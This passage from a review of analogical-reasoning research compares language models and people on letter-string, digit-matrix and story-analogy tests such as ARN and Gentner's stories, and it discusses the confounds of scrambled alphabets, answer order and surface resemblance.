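The same study included a number version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test of geometric patterns mentioned earlier. In a digit matrix, the solver sees a grid of three rows and three columns with one cell missing, and has to work out the rules that govern the rest. There are three basic rules. A digit can stay constant along a row or column, the same three digits can appear in every row in a different order, or the digits can go up or down by 1 or 2. A harder problem combines several rules by putting more than one digit in each cell. This invented one has two:

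| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 8 | 5 4 | 1 6 |
| 3 4 | 6 6 | 2 8 |
| 4 6 | 7 8 | ? |

The left-hand digits rise by 1 down each column, so the missing digit is 3. The right-hand digits are 4, 6 and 8 in some order in every row, so the missing digit is 4, and the answer is 3 4.

Another group of problems uses logical rules. For example, the third cell of a row may contain the digits that appear in exactly one of the first two cells, so a row that starts with 4 1 and 1 3 ends with 4 3. These problems are harder when matching digits are in different positions in their cells.

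In Raven's original test, a person first has to separate the shapes in the pictures and notice which of their features matter. Digit matrices remove this step because each digit is already a separate item in a fixed place. People's error rates were nevertheless very similar on the two tests.

### GPT-3 against students

The researchers compared a late-2022 version of GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, testing 57 students on the letter strings and 40 on the matrices. Without any solved examples, GPT-3 beat the students' average on both tests. On letter strings, its odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.76 times the students'. On matrices, its odds were 1.88 times the students' when solvers wrote the answer and 6.27 times the students' when they chose from eight options. The students varied a lot, and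 one got every matrix right.

Many of the same problems were hard for both GPT-3 and the students, which the researchers took as a sign of human-like reasoning, but the effects often differed in size. Each generalisation step cut the students' odds of a correct answer by about a third and GPT-3's by about half. Putting matching digits in different positions in the logic problems halved the students' odds and cut GPT-3's by 94 per cent. Rules with rising or falling digits also reduced GPT-3's performance much more than the students'. In problems with only the other two basic rules, the missing digits already appear elsewhere in the grid, so a solver can find them by copying.

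### Scrambled alphabets and a moved blank

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter-string problems appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 might have been trained on similar ones. When they asked ChatGPT for an example of a Copycat problem, it gave one. They also thought that GPT-3's trouble with complex problems might simply reflect fewer solutions to them on the web.

To test this, they shuffled the alphabet, beginning x y l k w b f z t, and printed the new order above each question. With this counterfactual alphabet, the rules stay the same, but remembering the normal alphabet no longer helps. They also widened the interval from one letter to two, so that in the normal alphabet a b c d would become a b c f instead of a b c e.

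With both changes, GPT-3 got fewer than 10 per cent right on four of the six transformations. It did about as well as before only on removing a repeated letter and sorting, the two transformations whose answers use only letters already in the question. The 121 students Hodel and West tested did about as well on the changed problems as on the originals. One of the original researchers had predicted that the changes would make the problems much harder for people too.

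Mitchell, of Copycat, returned to the subject with Martha Lewis. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet and also made "alphabets" out of symbols. They gave the problems to 263 people online and to three OpenAI models. The scores below are averages over all the alphabets, including the normal one:

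| | No steps | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 49% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 27% | 22% | 20% |

(The two- and three-step problems did not use symbol alphabets, and neither did GPT-3's one-step problems.)

On problems with no generalisation steps, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse as the alphabet became less familiar. The gap between people and models narrowed on harder problems, mainly because people did badly on them too. At three steps, neither people nor models did much worse with an unfamiliar alphabet than with the normal one. The harder problems are therefore weaker evidence of whether the models relied on familiar sequences.

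Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking directly which letter came after or before another. GPT-4 was right every time about the next letter and at least 97 per cent of the time about the one before, but it often failed to find the neighbouring letter as part of an analogy.

Their digit-matrix experiment used two variants of the test. One replaced the digits with symbols, and the other allowed the missing cell to be anywhere in the grid, not only at the bottom right.

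| | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 70% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 79% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 79% | 48% |

Unfamiliar symbols made almost no difference, but moving the blank eliminated the models' lead over people. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions, so it had not misread the grid. One likely reason is that when the blank is at the bottom right, the answer is also the next thing in the text, which is what language models learn to predict. GPT-4 may have been continuing a sequence as much as working out rules that hold across the grid.

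### Was it only counting?

The original team had already answered Hodel and West, along with an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell that covered only letter strings. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) pointed out that they had written the digit matrices from scratch, so GPT-3 could not have seen them before. They also argued that the scrambled alphabet tests something other than analogy, because finding the letter two places after f requires working out each letter's position in the list, and language models of the time were known to be bad at counting.

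To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code. In one problem, which used Hodel and West's alphabet, q a h v changed to q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f in the same way. It wrote a short program to look up the positions of the letters in the example, counting from zero. They were 12, 13, 14 and 15 before the change and 12, 13, 14 and 17 after it. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves forward two places, used code again to find the letter two places after f, and correctly answered k w b t.

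With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people on 120 problems, but it did significantly worse without code. A second scrambled alphabet gave nearly the same results. People in this study found the wider interval harder, while Hodel and West's students did not.

However, the improvement could have come from written reasoning as well as from GPT-4's ability to count with code. The prompt for the version without code asked for only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length before answering.

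Even with code, GPT-4 made 50 errors in the 120 problems. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of them, or 46 per cent, followed another valid rule. For example, the answer key treats the change from x k l y w to x y l k w as sorting, but swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect and gives a different answer for the next string. The rate was similar for people in Lewis and Mitchell's data, at 39 per cent. Scores on these tests therefore understate how often both people and models find a rule that works.

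GPT-4 did worst on fixing a sequence, giving the intended answer to none of the 20 problems. It also missed nine of the ten problems that asked it to extend a sequence with an interval of two. In those nine, it assumed the interval was one instead of using code to measure it. Webb and colleagues take this as further evidence that GPT-4 has trouble counting. The errors could equally come from failing to notice what had changed in the example, which is part of making the analogy.

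Lewis and Mitchell answered that solving these problems only requires understanding "next" and "previous" and applying them to the list on the page, not knowing that b is the sixth letter of a strange alphabet. They added that Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter strings, so turning letters into numbers and subtracting them defeats the purpose of the test.

Their reply is convincing for an interval of one, because GPT-4 could name neighbouring letters without code but still failed the analogies. The counting argument is stronger for an interval of two, which their checks did not cover. Difficulty with counting does not explain the moved-blank result, since that problem needs no more counting than the original.

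### Children and unfamiliar alphabets

Perhaps the scrambled alphabet is an unfair test, and anyone who knows the normal alphabet well would struggle with another one. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* with 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. Each was given five short problems in the Latin alphabet, then the same kinds of problem in the Greek alphabet, and then in a made-up list of symbols that began \* @ % !. The children, who went to school in the Netherlands, did not know the Greek letters, which the researchers called "secret code".

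| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children with the Latin alphabet but clearly worse with symbols. The children scored no lower with symbols than with letters. Knowing the alphabet can't have helped them with the symbols, so they must have carried over the idea of an ordered list.

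Stevenson and colleagues then tried to find which skill the models lacked. The models were good at naming the next or previous item in a list but worse at finding an item two places away, which supports part of the counting argument. They had no trouble repeating letters or symbols in any alphabet, because repetition does not depend on order. But Claude 3.5 found neighbours about equally well in all three alphabets, and its analogy scores still fell from 68 to 46 per cent, so a failure to find its place in the list does not explain the drop, at least for that model.

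The models also made a kind of error that none of the children or adults made. If a b changes to a c, a model might turn g h into g c, copying the letter c instead of moving to the next letter. Between 5 and 21 per cent of each model's answers were literal in this way. In Hofstadter's terms, the models sometimes chose a rule at the wrong level of abstraction.

In this test, the researchers also limited each model's answers to about ten tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. That is enough for the letters of the answer but not for any reasoning, whereas children can take their time.

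### Reasoning models on a scrambled alphabet

Reasoning models avoid this limit because they write out their working before they answer. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five recent models the scrambled-alphabet problems from Webb and colleagues' reply. Each model answered 600 problems at an interval of one and 600 at an interval of two, spread evenly over the six transformations.

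| | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Weakest transformation at interval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% | Extend the sequence, 93% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% | Fix the sequence, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% | Sort, 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% | Fix the sequence, 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% | Fix the sequence, 7% |

In the earlier study, people averaged 51.5 per cent at an interval of two. Four of the five models beat that, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes. It is therefore no longer true that language models in general cannot handle a scrambled alphabet. Reasoning effort also matters, since GPT-5.4 scored 89.33 per cent at an interval of one when set to low effort.

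The differences between models are still large, and some of the low scores are hard to interpret. Qwen3.8-27B solved most of the problems but only 3 per cent of those that required fixing a sequence. GPT-4 with code had also failed on this transformation, and at an interval of two all ten of its errors followed another valid rule. Qwen may also have followed a valid rule that differed from the answer key, but Long and colleagues scored only exact matches and did not classify the errors.

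The human score is only a rough guide for comparison. It comes from 97 people who each did six problems online in a few minutes, and answers based on alternative rules were marked wrong for them too.

The test is also narrow. It uses a single scrambled alphabet, which Hodel and West published in 2023. Every question has the same form as its example, with no generalisation steps, so the test covers only the easiest of the four levels in the original grading. The problems have been online since the 2024 reply, so a 2026 model may have seen them in training, though GLM-5.3's results suggest that this alone is not enough to do well.

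No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested reasoning models on two- or three-step letter strings. The best available scores on those levels are from 2024, when GPT-4 got about 20 per cent and people got about 30. These scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Because people also scored low, it would be hard to tell whether a model that did well was a very good solver or just happened to prefer the same rules as the test-writer.

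### Harder matrices

A more recent matrix test, *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025), extends I-RAVEN, a computer-generated version of Raven's test. In the text form, numbers stand for the features of each shape, such as its size and colour. The solver chooses among eight answers, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. I-RAVEN-X widens the grid from three columns to ten and lets each feature take up to 1,000 values instead of 10.

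Two reasoning models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, took the test alongside the older GPT-4 and Llama 3. The two pairs differed most on arithmetic rules, where one value in a row comes from adding or subtracting the others. On the original grids, the older models averaged 59.3 per cent correct on these features and the reasoning models 80.5 per cent. On the wide grids with 1,000 values, the older models fell to 4.4 per cent and the reasoning models to 63.0 per cent.

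These changes make the sums longer without making the analogy deeper, because the rules are the same and the numbers are still neatly labelled. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore also made the descriptions messier. They added up to ten irrelevant features with random values, and replaced exact values with a spread of possible values, as a person might have when looking at a blurry picture. The true value could have a probability as low as 51 per cent.

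| | Clean | Ten irrelevant features | Uncertain values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 81.0% | 69.8% | 75.6% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.8% | 77.0% | 63.0% | 23.2% |

Each change alone had a limited effect, but together they brought both models close to guessing. Arithmetic was not the main cause, because o3-mini still got 41 per cent of the arithmetic features right with both changes, compared with 46 per cent with the irrelevant features alone. Its score on whole problems fell much further, from 69.8 to 17.0 per cent. Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts may have hidden the pattern, or that the models could not keep track of several uncertain values at once. Both models are nearly two years old, so newer ones may do better. The test restores part of the task that the digit matrices had removed, because the solver has to decide which features matter before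 looking for a rule.

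## Stories with look-alike wrong answers

Stories can mislead a solver by resemblance far more than letter strings or number grids can, because they contain characters, places, jobs and turns of phrase. In the usual story test, the solver reads a base story and chooses which of two other stories is the better analogy. The test-writer can make the wrong story resemble the base at least as much as the right one does.

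### Gentner's stories

In 1993, Dedre Gentner and two colleagues published a widely used set of stories as part of a study of how people remember and compare stories. It has 18 base stories, each with four possible targets. In one base story, a hunter shoots at Karla, an old hawk, with crude arrows without feathers, and misses. Karla realises that the hunter wants feathers and offers a few of her own, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Two of the targets replace the hawk with Zerdia, a small country that makes the world's smartest computer, and the hunter with its warlike neighbour, Gagrach.

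| | Hawk (base) | Zerdia, right answer | Zerdia, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack | Fails, because the arrows are poor | Fails, because the missiles are badly aimed | Succeeds, with missiles that Zerdia's own computers guide |
| The handover | Follows the attack, when Karla sees what the hunter wants | Follows the attack, when Zerdia sees what Gagrach wants | Comes before the attack, to obtain a promise of peace |
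| The promise | Follows from the hunter's gratitude | Follows from Gagrach's pleasure at the offer | Is what Zerdia hoped to buy, and does not prevent the attack |

Both Zerdia stories contain an attack, a handover, a promise and a moment of realisation, so a solver that only lists events will find the same ones in each. The stories differ in which event causes which, or in Gentner's terms, in their higher-order relations. The other two targets use the same two plots with an eagle and a sportsman as the characters, so they also resemble the base on the surface.

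*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested GPT-3 and 54 students on these stories. They could choose either target story or answer that both were equally good. Of the study's four kinds of test, this was the only one on which the students clearly beat GPT-3, whose odds of a correct answer were 0.37 times theirs. Fifteen of the students chose the right story every time. The study's significance tests imply that GPT-3 answered 27 of 36 near questions and 24 of 36 far ones correctly. The far score, 67 per cent, was not reliably better than 50 per cent, which the researchers used as a cautious estimate of chance. In a brief test, GPT-4 was almost perfect on the near questions and got 27 of 36 far ones right, or 75 per cent.

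GPT-3 did not always give a good reason for a right answer. It chose the correct Zerdia story and explained that in both stories a protagonist offers something valuable in exchange for a promise of peace. That explanation fits the wrong Zerdia story better, since it is the only one in which Zerdia sells a computer to get the promise.

The set-up also left out the hardest comparison that Gentner's stories allow, in which GPT-3 would have to choose between the country that behaves like Karla and the eagle that only looks like her. The researchers always paired the two eagle stories with each other and the two country stories with each other, so both choices resembled the hawk story about equally on the surface.

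### Answer order and wording

Lewis and Mitchell noticed in that study's data that GPT-4 did much better when the right story came first. They repeated the far questions with GPT-4 and with 240 people online, each of whom answered six.

| | Right story first | Right story second | Both orders | Both orders, right story reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original study | 16 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 75% | not tested |
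| GPT-4, repeat | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 86% | 72% |
| People | 78% | 78% | 78% | 70% |

In the repeat, GPT-4 answered all 18 questions correctly when the right story came first, but missed five of them when it came second, although swapping the candidates does not change the analogy. If a question counts only when GPT-4 gets it right in both orders, its score falls from 86 to 72 per cent. People's accuracy did not depend on the order.

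The last column of the table concerns a shortcut in the stories themselves. A solver could pick the right target story by comparing the sentences in order, without working out why anyone does anything. In one base story, a mule called Julius sees some pears, suspects they are rotten, decides to get some and find out, cannot reach them and is disappointed. The right target matches this almost sentence by sentence. A girl called Cindy sees some records, suspects they are bad, decides to buy them and find out, cannot afford them and is disappointed. In the wrong target, the events come in a different order. Cindy wants the records, cannot afford them, and then tells herself they are probably boring.

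Lewis and Mitchell rewrote each correct target to remove this parallel. GPT-4's score fell 14 points and people's fell 8, so the parallel had probably helped both. They caution that 18 stories are too few to show whether GPT-4 lost more. The rewriting may also have made some analogies less complete. The new version of Cindy's story, for example, has three sentences instead of six.

Some of GPT-4's answers depended on where a story appeared on the page, but it still scored at least as high as the online participants in both versions, so these results do not show that it was worse at finding the analogy. The stories were also available for download well before the tests. GPT-3 could not complete them from memory when the original team tested it, but later models may have been trained on them.

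### How ARN makes its questions

Eighteen stories are too few to separate the effects of structure and surface. ARN, the benchmark that introduced the near and far "disanalogies" described earlier, has 1,096 questions. Sourati and colleagues built it mostly by program, from an existing collection called ePiC. Crowdworkers had written its 2,500 short stories, each to illustrate one of 250 proverbs, such as "you are never too old to learn". The construction had five steps:

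1. The researchers merged proverbs with the same meaning, which left 223, and rewrote stories that did not fit their proverb.
2. GPT-3.5 listed five surface elements of each story: its characters, their relationships, their actions, their goals and the location. A graduate student checked 100 stories and found that more than 94 per cent of the listed items were really there.
3. Another program turned each list into a vector, in the same spirit as the word vectors in parallelogram tests, and compared stories element by element. Two stories matched on an element if their vectors were similar enough.
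4. For the wrong answers, the researchers took stories that matched the base on some elements but had a different proverb. A story that matched on three or more counted as near, which makes it a look-alike. A story that matched on fewer counted as far.
5. For the right answers, they took stories with the same proverb as the base. The far analogue was the one whose vector was most distant from that of the base. The collection had no near analogues, because its stories for any one proverb differ widely, so GPT-3.5 drafted them from the proverb and a list of elements to include, and the researchers edited the drafts.

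The test has 548 pairs of a base story and a wrong answer. The wrong answer is a look-alike in 254 pairs and unlike the base story in the other 294. Each pair appears once with a near analogue and once with a far one, which makes 1,096 questions in four groups.

### A far analogue against a look-alike

In one question from the hardest group, the base story is about Johnny, who has too many projects and too many short deadlines. Johnny keeps working as hard as he can, and his boss notices and offers him a raise and a choice of future projects. The candidates are:

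- A woman is devastated when a relationship ends and spends days in bed, crying. A friend persuades her to go to a party, where she meets someone. Tomorrow is their second anniversary.
- A man has worked hard in the same job for ten years without a pay rise. He asks his boss for one, and the boss curtly refuses. He decides to do as little as possible from then on.

The second story has a job, a boss, hard work and a question of pay, just like Johnny's. Unlike Johnny, though, the man gets no reward for his hard work and gives up. The first story is the right answer because it also moves from misery to a happy outcome, even though it shares almost no objects with Johnny's.

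Johnny's boss offers him a raise after noticing his hard work, so his effort causes the reward. The woman's happy ending instead follows from a friend's persuasion and a lucky meeting. A solver who followed Gentner's theory strictly would look for the same causal links in both stories and find the match incomplete. It is still a better match than the alternative story, which has no link between effort and reward.

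### Scores on the four groups

Sourati and colleagues told the models that stories can correspond in the "high-level message they strive to convey" and asked which candidate matched the base story better. The prompt included no solved examples, and guessing would score 50 per cent. The embedding baseline, the simplest solver in the table, turns each whole story into a vector and chooses the candidate whose vector is closest to the base story's.

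| | Near analogue, unlike wrong answer | Near analogue, look-alike | Far analogue, unlike wrong answer | Far analogue, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 97.2% | 96.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 92.5% | 57.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.1% | 81.3% | 50.4% | 21.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.9% | 81.4% | 44.5% | 35.4% |
| UnifiedQA 11B | 60.7% | 61.2% | 54.8% | 74.6% |
| Embedding baseline | 84.3% | 71.5% | 12.6% | 1.0% |

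These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to what language models can do now, but the scores below 50 per cent are still informative. A solver that could not tell the stories apart would be right about half the time. GPT-4 was right on only 29.1 per cent of the hardest questions and chose the look-alike on the other 71 per cent. Over 254 questions, that is too far below half to be bad luck, so GPT-4 must have been responding to some difference between the two stories that led it to the wrong one. The embedding baseline, which responds only to resemblance, chose the look-alike 99 per cent of the time.

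The look-alikes seem to have drawn GPT-4 away from analogies it could otherwise have found, as well as giving it a fallback when it found none. If GPT-4 had spotted the shared message on 29 per cent of questions and gone by resemblance on the rest, it would have scored about 38 per cent in the third group, where resemblance alone gives the right answer 12.6 per cent of the time (29 per cent plus 12.6 per cent of the remaining 71). It scored 57.1 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two groups use different wrong answers.

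In the third group, the right and wrong answers are both supposed to be unlike the base, so the embedding baseline should score about 50 per cent. It scored 12.6 per cent, because the researchers had chosen the most distant same-proverb story as the right answer, while the wrong answer still matched the base on one or two elements. In both groups of far questions, then, the wrong answer tends to resemble the base more than the right answer does, though the difference is smaller in the third group.

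When Sourati and colleagues asked only for the most similar story, GPT-4's score on the hardest group fell from 29.1 to 17.7 per cent, so the instruction to look for a message had some effect. They also varied the kind of surface match in the wrong answers. Shared actions misled the models more than shared characters or places.

GPT-4's explanations referred to messages even when its answers were wrong. In one base story, a bee pollinates a flower at night instead of in the early morning, and the flower wilts. The right answer is a story about a pastor who preaches for more than two hours at a football tournament, where people have come to play. GPT-4 explained that going against the expected order can have bad consequences. This message fits the pastor story, but GPT-4 chose one about a princess who rejects a flatterer.

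### Solved examples

Sourati and colleagues then put two, four or six solved questions in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gained nearly ten points on far analogies, but their scores on near analogies dropped. GPT-4 changed less, improving slightly on far analogies and doing slightly worse on near ones. GPT-3.5 also improved on far analogies when all the solved questions were near analogies.

Examples with written reasoning helped more than plain examples. They gave the proverb behind each story before the answer, and the models followed the same steps. With these examples, the two GPT models scored up to 30 points higher on far analogies than with no examples. Their scores on near analogies still fell, but by less than with plain examples. The best overall result was still about halfway between guessing and the human score.

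The two effects together suggest that part of the gain came from a change in bias. If the examples had only made the models better at recognizing a shared message, scores on near analogies should have risen too, or at least held steady. Instead, they fell while scores on far analogies rose, as would happen if the models had learned to rely less on resemblance. The written reasoning probably did more than that, because it made the models state each story's message before comparing the stories, and the answer key depends entirely on the message.

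### What the answer key measures

Sourati and colleagues justify using a shared proverb as the sign of shared structure by describing a proverb as an abstract summary of a story's causal structure. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, disagree, although two of them, Yifan Jiang and Filip Ilievski, also helped to build ARN. They looked at how the base and the right answer correspond, and found three patterns:

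- The events of the two stories match in order, as structure-mapping theory requires.
- Only the outcomes match, and the events that lead up to them hardly matter.
- The stories have opposite events and opposite outcomes but illustrate the same rule. In one such pair, the children in one story are faithful and those in the other are unfaithful.

A solver that aligns events one by one can handle only the first pattern. In the third pattern, the right answer contradicts the base story at nearly every step, and so does a look-alike with a reversed ending. To tell them apart, the solver must know which rule the writer had in mind. Khojasteh and colleagues argue that matching final messages is therefore a different task from aligning relations.

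Their experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, give some support to this. They split each ARN story into sentences. The model got 88 per cent of the near analogies right when they asked it to compare messages, but 52 per cent when they asked it to match the events of the two stories and choose the candidate that aligned better. On far analogies, the second instruction raised its score slightly, from 47 to 52 per cent. The drop on near analogies could mean that the model had been inferring messages without aligning the stories, or only that a small model could not follow the more complicated instruction.

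The use of GPT-3.5 to draft stories creates another possible shortcut. In both groups of near questions, GPT-3.5 drafted the right answer, while a crowdworker wrote the wrong one, often with shaky grammar. For example, the right answer for a base story about a woman dissatisfied with a gift of perfume begins "Once upon a time, two lifelong buddies stumbled upon a mysterious box". A solver that preferred the more polished story could do well on near questions without comparing either candidate with the base. The researchers' editing may have reduced this difference in style. The shortcut is not available on far questions, where both candidates come from the original collection, so some of the gap between near and far scores may reflect who wrote the stories.

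On far questions, the opposite shortcut works, which is to always choose the less similar story. Because the embedding baseline got 1 per cent of the hardest group right, this shortcut would get 99 per cent right without understanding the stories. It would also get 87 per cent of the other far group. Sourati and colleagues point this out, but reply that a model can't discover the shortcut because it sees each question separately. That is a good answer for the scores without solved examples, but a weaker one for prompts that contain solved far questions, since these show the model several right answers that look nothing like the base.

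One model's results look a little like this trick. UnifiedQA, which its makers had trained on question-answering tasks, got 74.6 per cent of the hardest group right, far more than GPT-4, but only about 61 per cent of the near questions. Sourati and colleagues credit its training in this question format. But a model that was good at finding shared messages should do at least as well on near questions as on the hardest far ones, because in near questions resemblance also points to the right answer. The trick does not fully explain the scores either, since it would get 87 per cent of the other far group right and UnifiedQA got only 54.8 per cent. UnifiedQA's score on the hardest group fell to 52.9 per cent when the prompt asked for the most similar story instead.

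The human scores come from two research assistants, who each answered 120 questions, 30 from each group. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.865, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The results show that careful readers can recover the intended answers and that the hardest group was only slightly harder for them, but not how a wider range of people would do. Lewis and Mitchell's online participants got 78 per cent on Gentner's far stories, where the wrong answer looked no more like the original story than the right answer did, but the two sets of stories differ too much for a direct comparison.

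### Newer models on two-choice questions

The strongest models in ARN's original table are now about three years old. In 2026, Khojasteh and colleagues reran the two-choice questions on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, mainly as a comparison for YARN, their program that separates reading stories from matching them. The models received each story as a list of short event phrases, such as "Johnny had too many projects", and had to match the events.

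| | Near analogues | Far analogues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct answer | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, step-by-step reasoning | 79% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct answer | 76% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step-by-step reasoning | 75% | 41% |

Both models still scored at or below chance on far analogies. Step-by-step reasoning helped Qwen on near analogies but hurt it on far ones, which suggests that the reasoning often supported the story that only looked right.

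The models were also inconsistent. Khojasteh and colleagues describe a question that Qwen answered twice, once from the full stories and once from the event phrases. Both times it identified one candidate as the opposite of the base. One time it rejected the candidate for that reason, and the other time it chose the candidate because the underlying structure was the same. The answer key sometimes rewards opposites, so either argument could be right. Both models are small, with about eight billion parameters, so these results don't show what the best models of 2026 would score.

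### Ranking twenty stories

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but on a different task. It reports that ARN's original triplets of base, right answer and wrong answer were "trivially solvable" in preliminary tests, but gives no scores and does not name the solvers. The claim cannot hold for every model, given Qwen's and Llama's results on far questions in the same spring, but it is plausible for much larger ones.

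The researchers replaced the choice between two stories with a ranking. For each base story, the model received 20 candidates in random order. The correct candidates shared the base story's proverb and included both near and far analogues. The wrong ones had a different proverb and included some that resembled the base story and some that didn't. The model scored every candidate from 0 to 10 and explained its top three choices. The researchers had first removed stories that a grammar-checking program rated as badly written, which cut the collection from 1,315 stories to 872.

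Their main measure is mean average precision. For each right candidate in a base story's ranked list, they calculate the share of candidates ranked at or above it that are right. The average of these shares is the story's score, and the final figure is the mean score over all base stories. For example, if a model ranks a story's four right candidates 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th, the shares are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/8, and the score is 0.81. A perfect ranking scores 1.

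McGovern and colleagues also report pairwise accuracy, which is how often a right candidate gets a higher score than a wrong one.

| | Mean average precision | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Llama 1B | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The 0.35 is hard to interpret alone because the score for a random ranking depends on how many of the 20 candidates in each set are right, and McGovern and colleagues do not give that number. If five were right, for example, a random order would average 0.35. Pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret because a random order averages 0.5 however many candidates are right. By that measure, the two Llama models did no better than random, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 clearly recognised many of the shared messages.

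These scores also give some information about far analogies, even without a breakdown. Suppose half of the right candidates were near analogues and GPT-5.2 ranked all of those above every wrong story. To reach 0.89 overall, it would still have had to rank the far analogues above the wrong stories about 78 per cent of the time. If fewer than half were far, the figure would be lower. The wrong candidates also included unlike stories, which are easier to reject than look-alikes, so a model could reach 0.89 and still rank a look-alike above a far analogue fairly often.

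#### Looking inside the model

The study's title refers to a comparison between a model's answers and the contents of its internal state. When a language model reads a story, it represents the text as long lists of numbers at each of its layers. Researchers train a small program, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether two stories share a proverb. If the probe succeeds where the model's answers fail, the model has information that it doesn't use.

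For ARN's stories, McGovern and colleagues found no such gap. The best probe on a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.35, the same as the model's own rankings. Comparing the stories' vectors directly scored 0.32. Single layers did about as well as all of them combined, so the researchers found no particular layer that stored the information. The small model seems to represent the shared message weakly or not at all, so a better prompt would probably not have helped much.

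The gap in the title appeared on a second task, finding parallel phrases in Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo. The probe scored 0.93, while the same model's own answers scored only 0.18. But a program that used only the distance between two phrases scored 0.98, because parallel phrases usually stand close together. The probe's high score is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the sermons' rhetoric.

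#### What the ranking leaves open

McGovern and colleagues report no human score on the ranking task, so it is unknown whether people would score above or below 0.82. People might do worse than they did with two choices, since they would have to keep 20 stories in mind and decide among proverbs with overlapping meanings. McGovern and colleagues also give no separate score for ranking far analogues against look-alikes, the case in which GPT-4 fell to 29.1 per cent.

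Any score is also only as reliable as the answer key. McGovern and colleagues give an example of a hard question whose proverb is "hindsight is always twenty-twenty". In the base story, Mark, a new chief executive, rushes into a bid for a small company, which proves a costly mistake months later. The right answer is about someone who put too much oil in the fryer and burned the turkey last year, the year before, and again a couple of months ago. The look-alike is about John, another new chief executive, who decides to change the microchip in a laptop and then realises the company will have to design a whole new laptop. John's story is also about a decision whose cost becomes clear only later, so it would be reasonable for a model to rank it highly. The cook repeats the same mistake, which is an odd illustration of hindsight.

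Finally, the models may have seen the material in training. The ePiC stories came out with their proverbs in 2022 and ARN came out in 2023, well before GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model that remembered which proverb belonged to which story could rank the candidates without comparing them. Testing the models on newly written stories would show how much of the 0.82 depends on memory, but McGovern and colleagues did not do this.

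## Long stories and searching for an analogue

Nearly all the tests so far give the solver both halves of the analogy. Outside a test, someone with a new problem has to think of a similar old one unaided. Experiments on people since 1980 have found that thinking of the old problem is often harder than using it once somebody points it out.

### Noticing an analogue and using one

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave university students a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. The students had to work out how a doctor could use rays to destroy a patient's inoperable stomach tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the tissue they pass through, and weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time, so that they are strong only where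 they meet.

Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off and a small group would not. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all reach the fortress at the same time.

| What students read before the tumour problem | Students | Found the converging rays |
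|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The fortress story, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| The fortress story and two irrelevant ones, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The fortress story and two irrelevant ones, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| The fortress story alone, no hint | 17 | 41% |

In the last three rows, the students had memorised the stories as a recall exercise. The hint was only that one of the stories might help. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, at about 33 of its 43 statements, so forgetting does not explain the gap between 92 and 20 per cent. The 20 per cent figure probably overstates how many students used the story, because two of the three successful students gave incomplete solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories.

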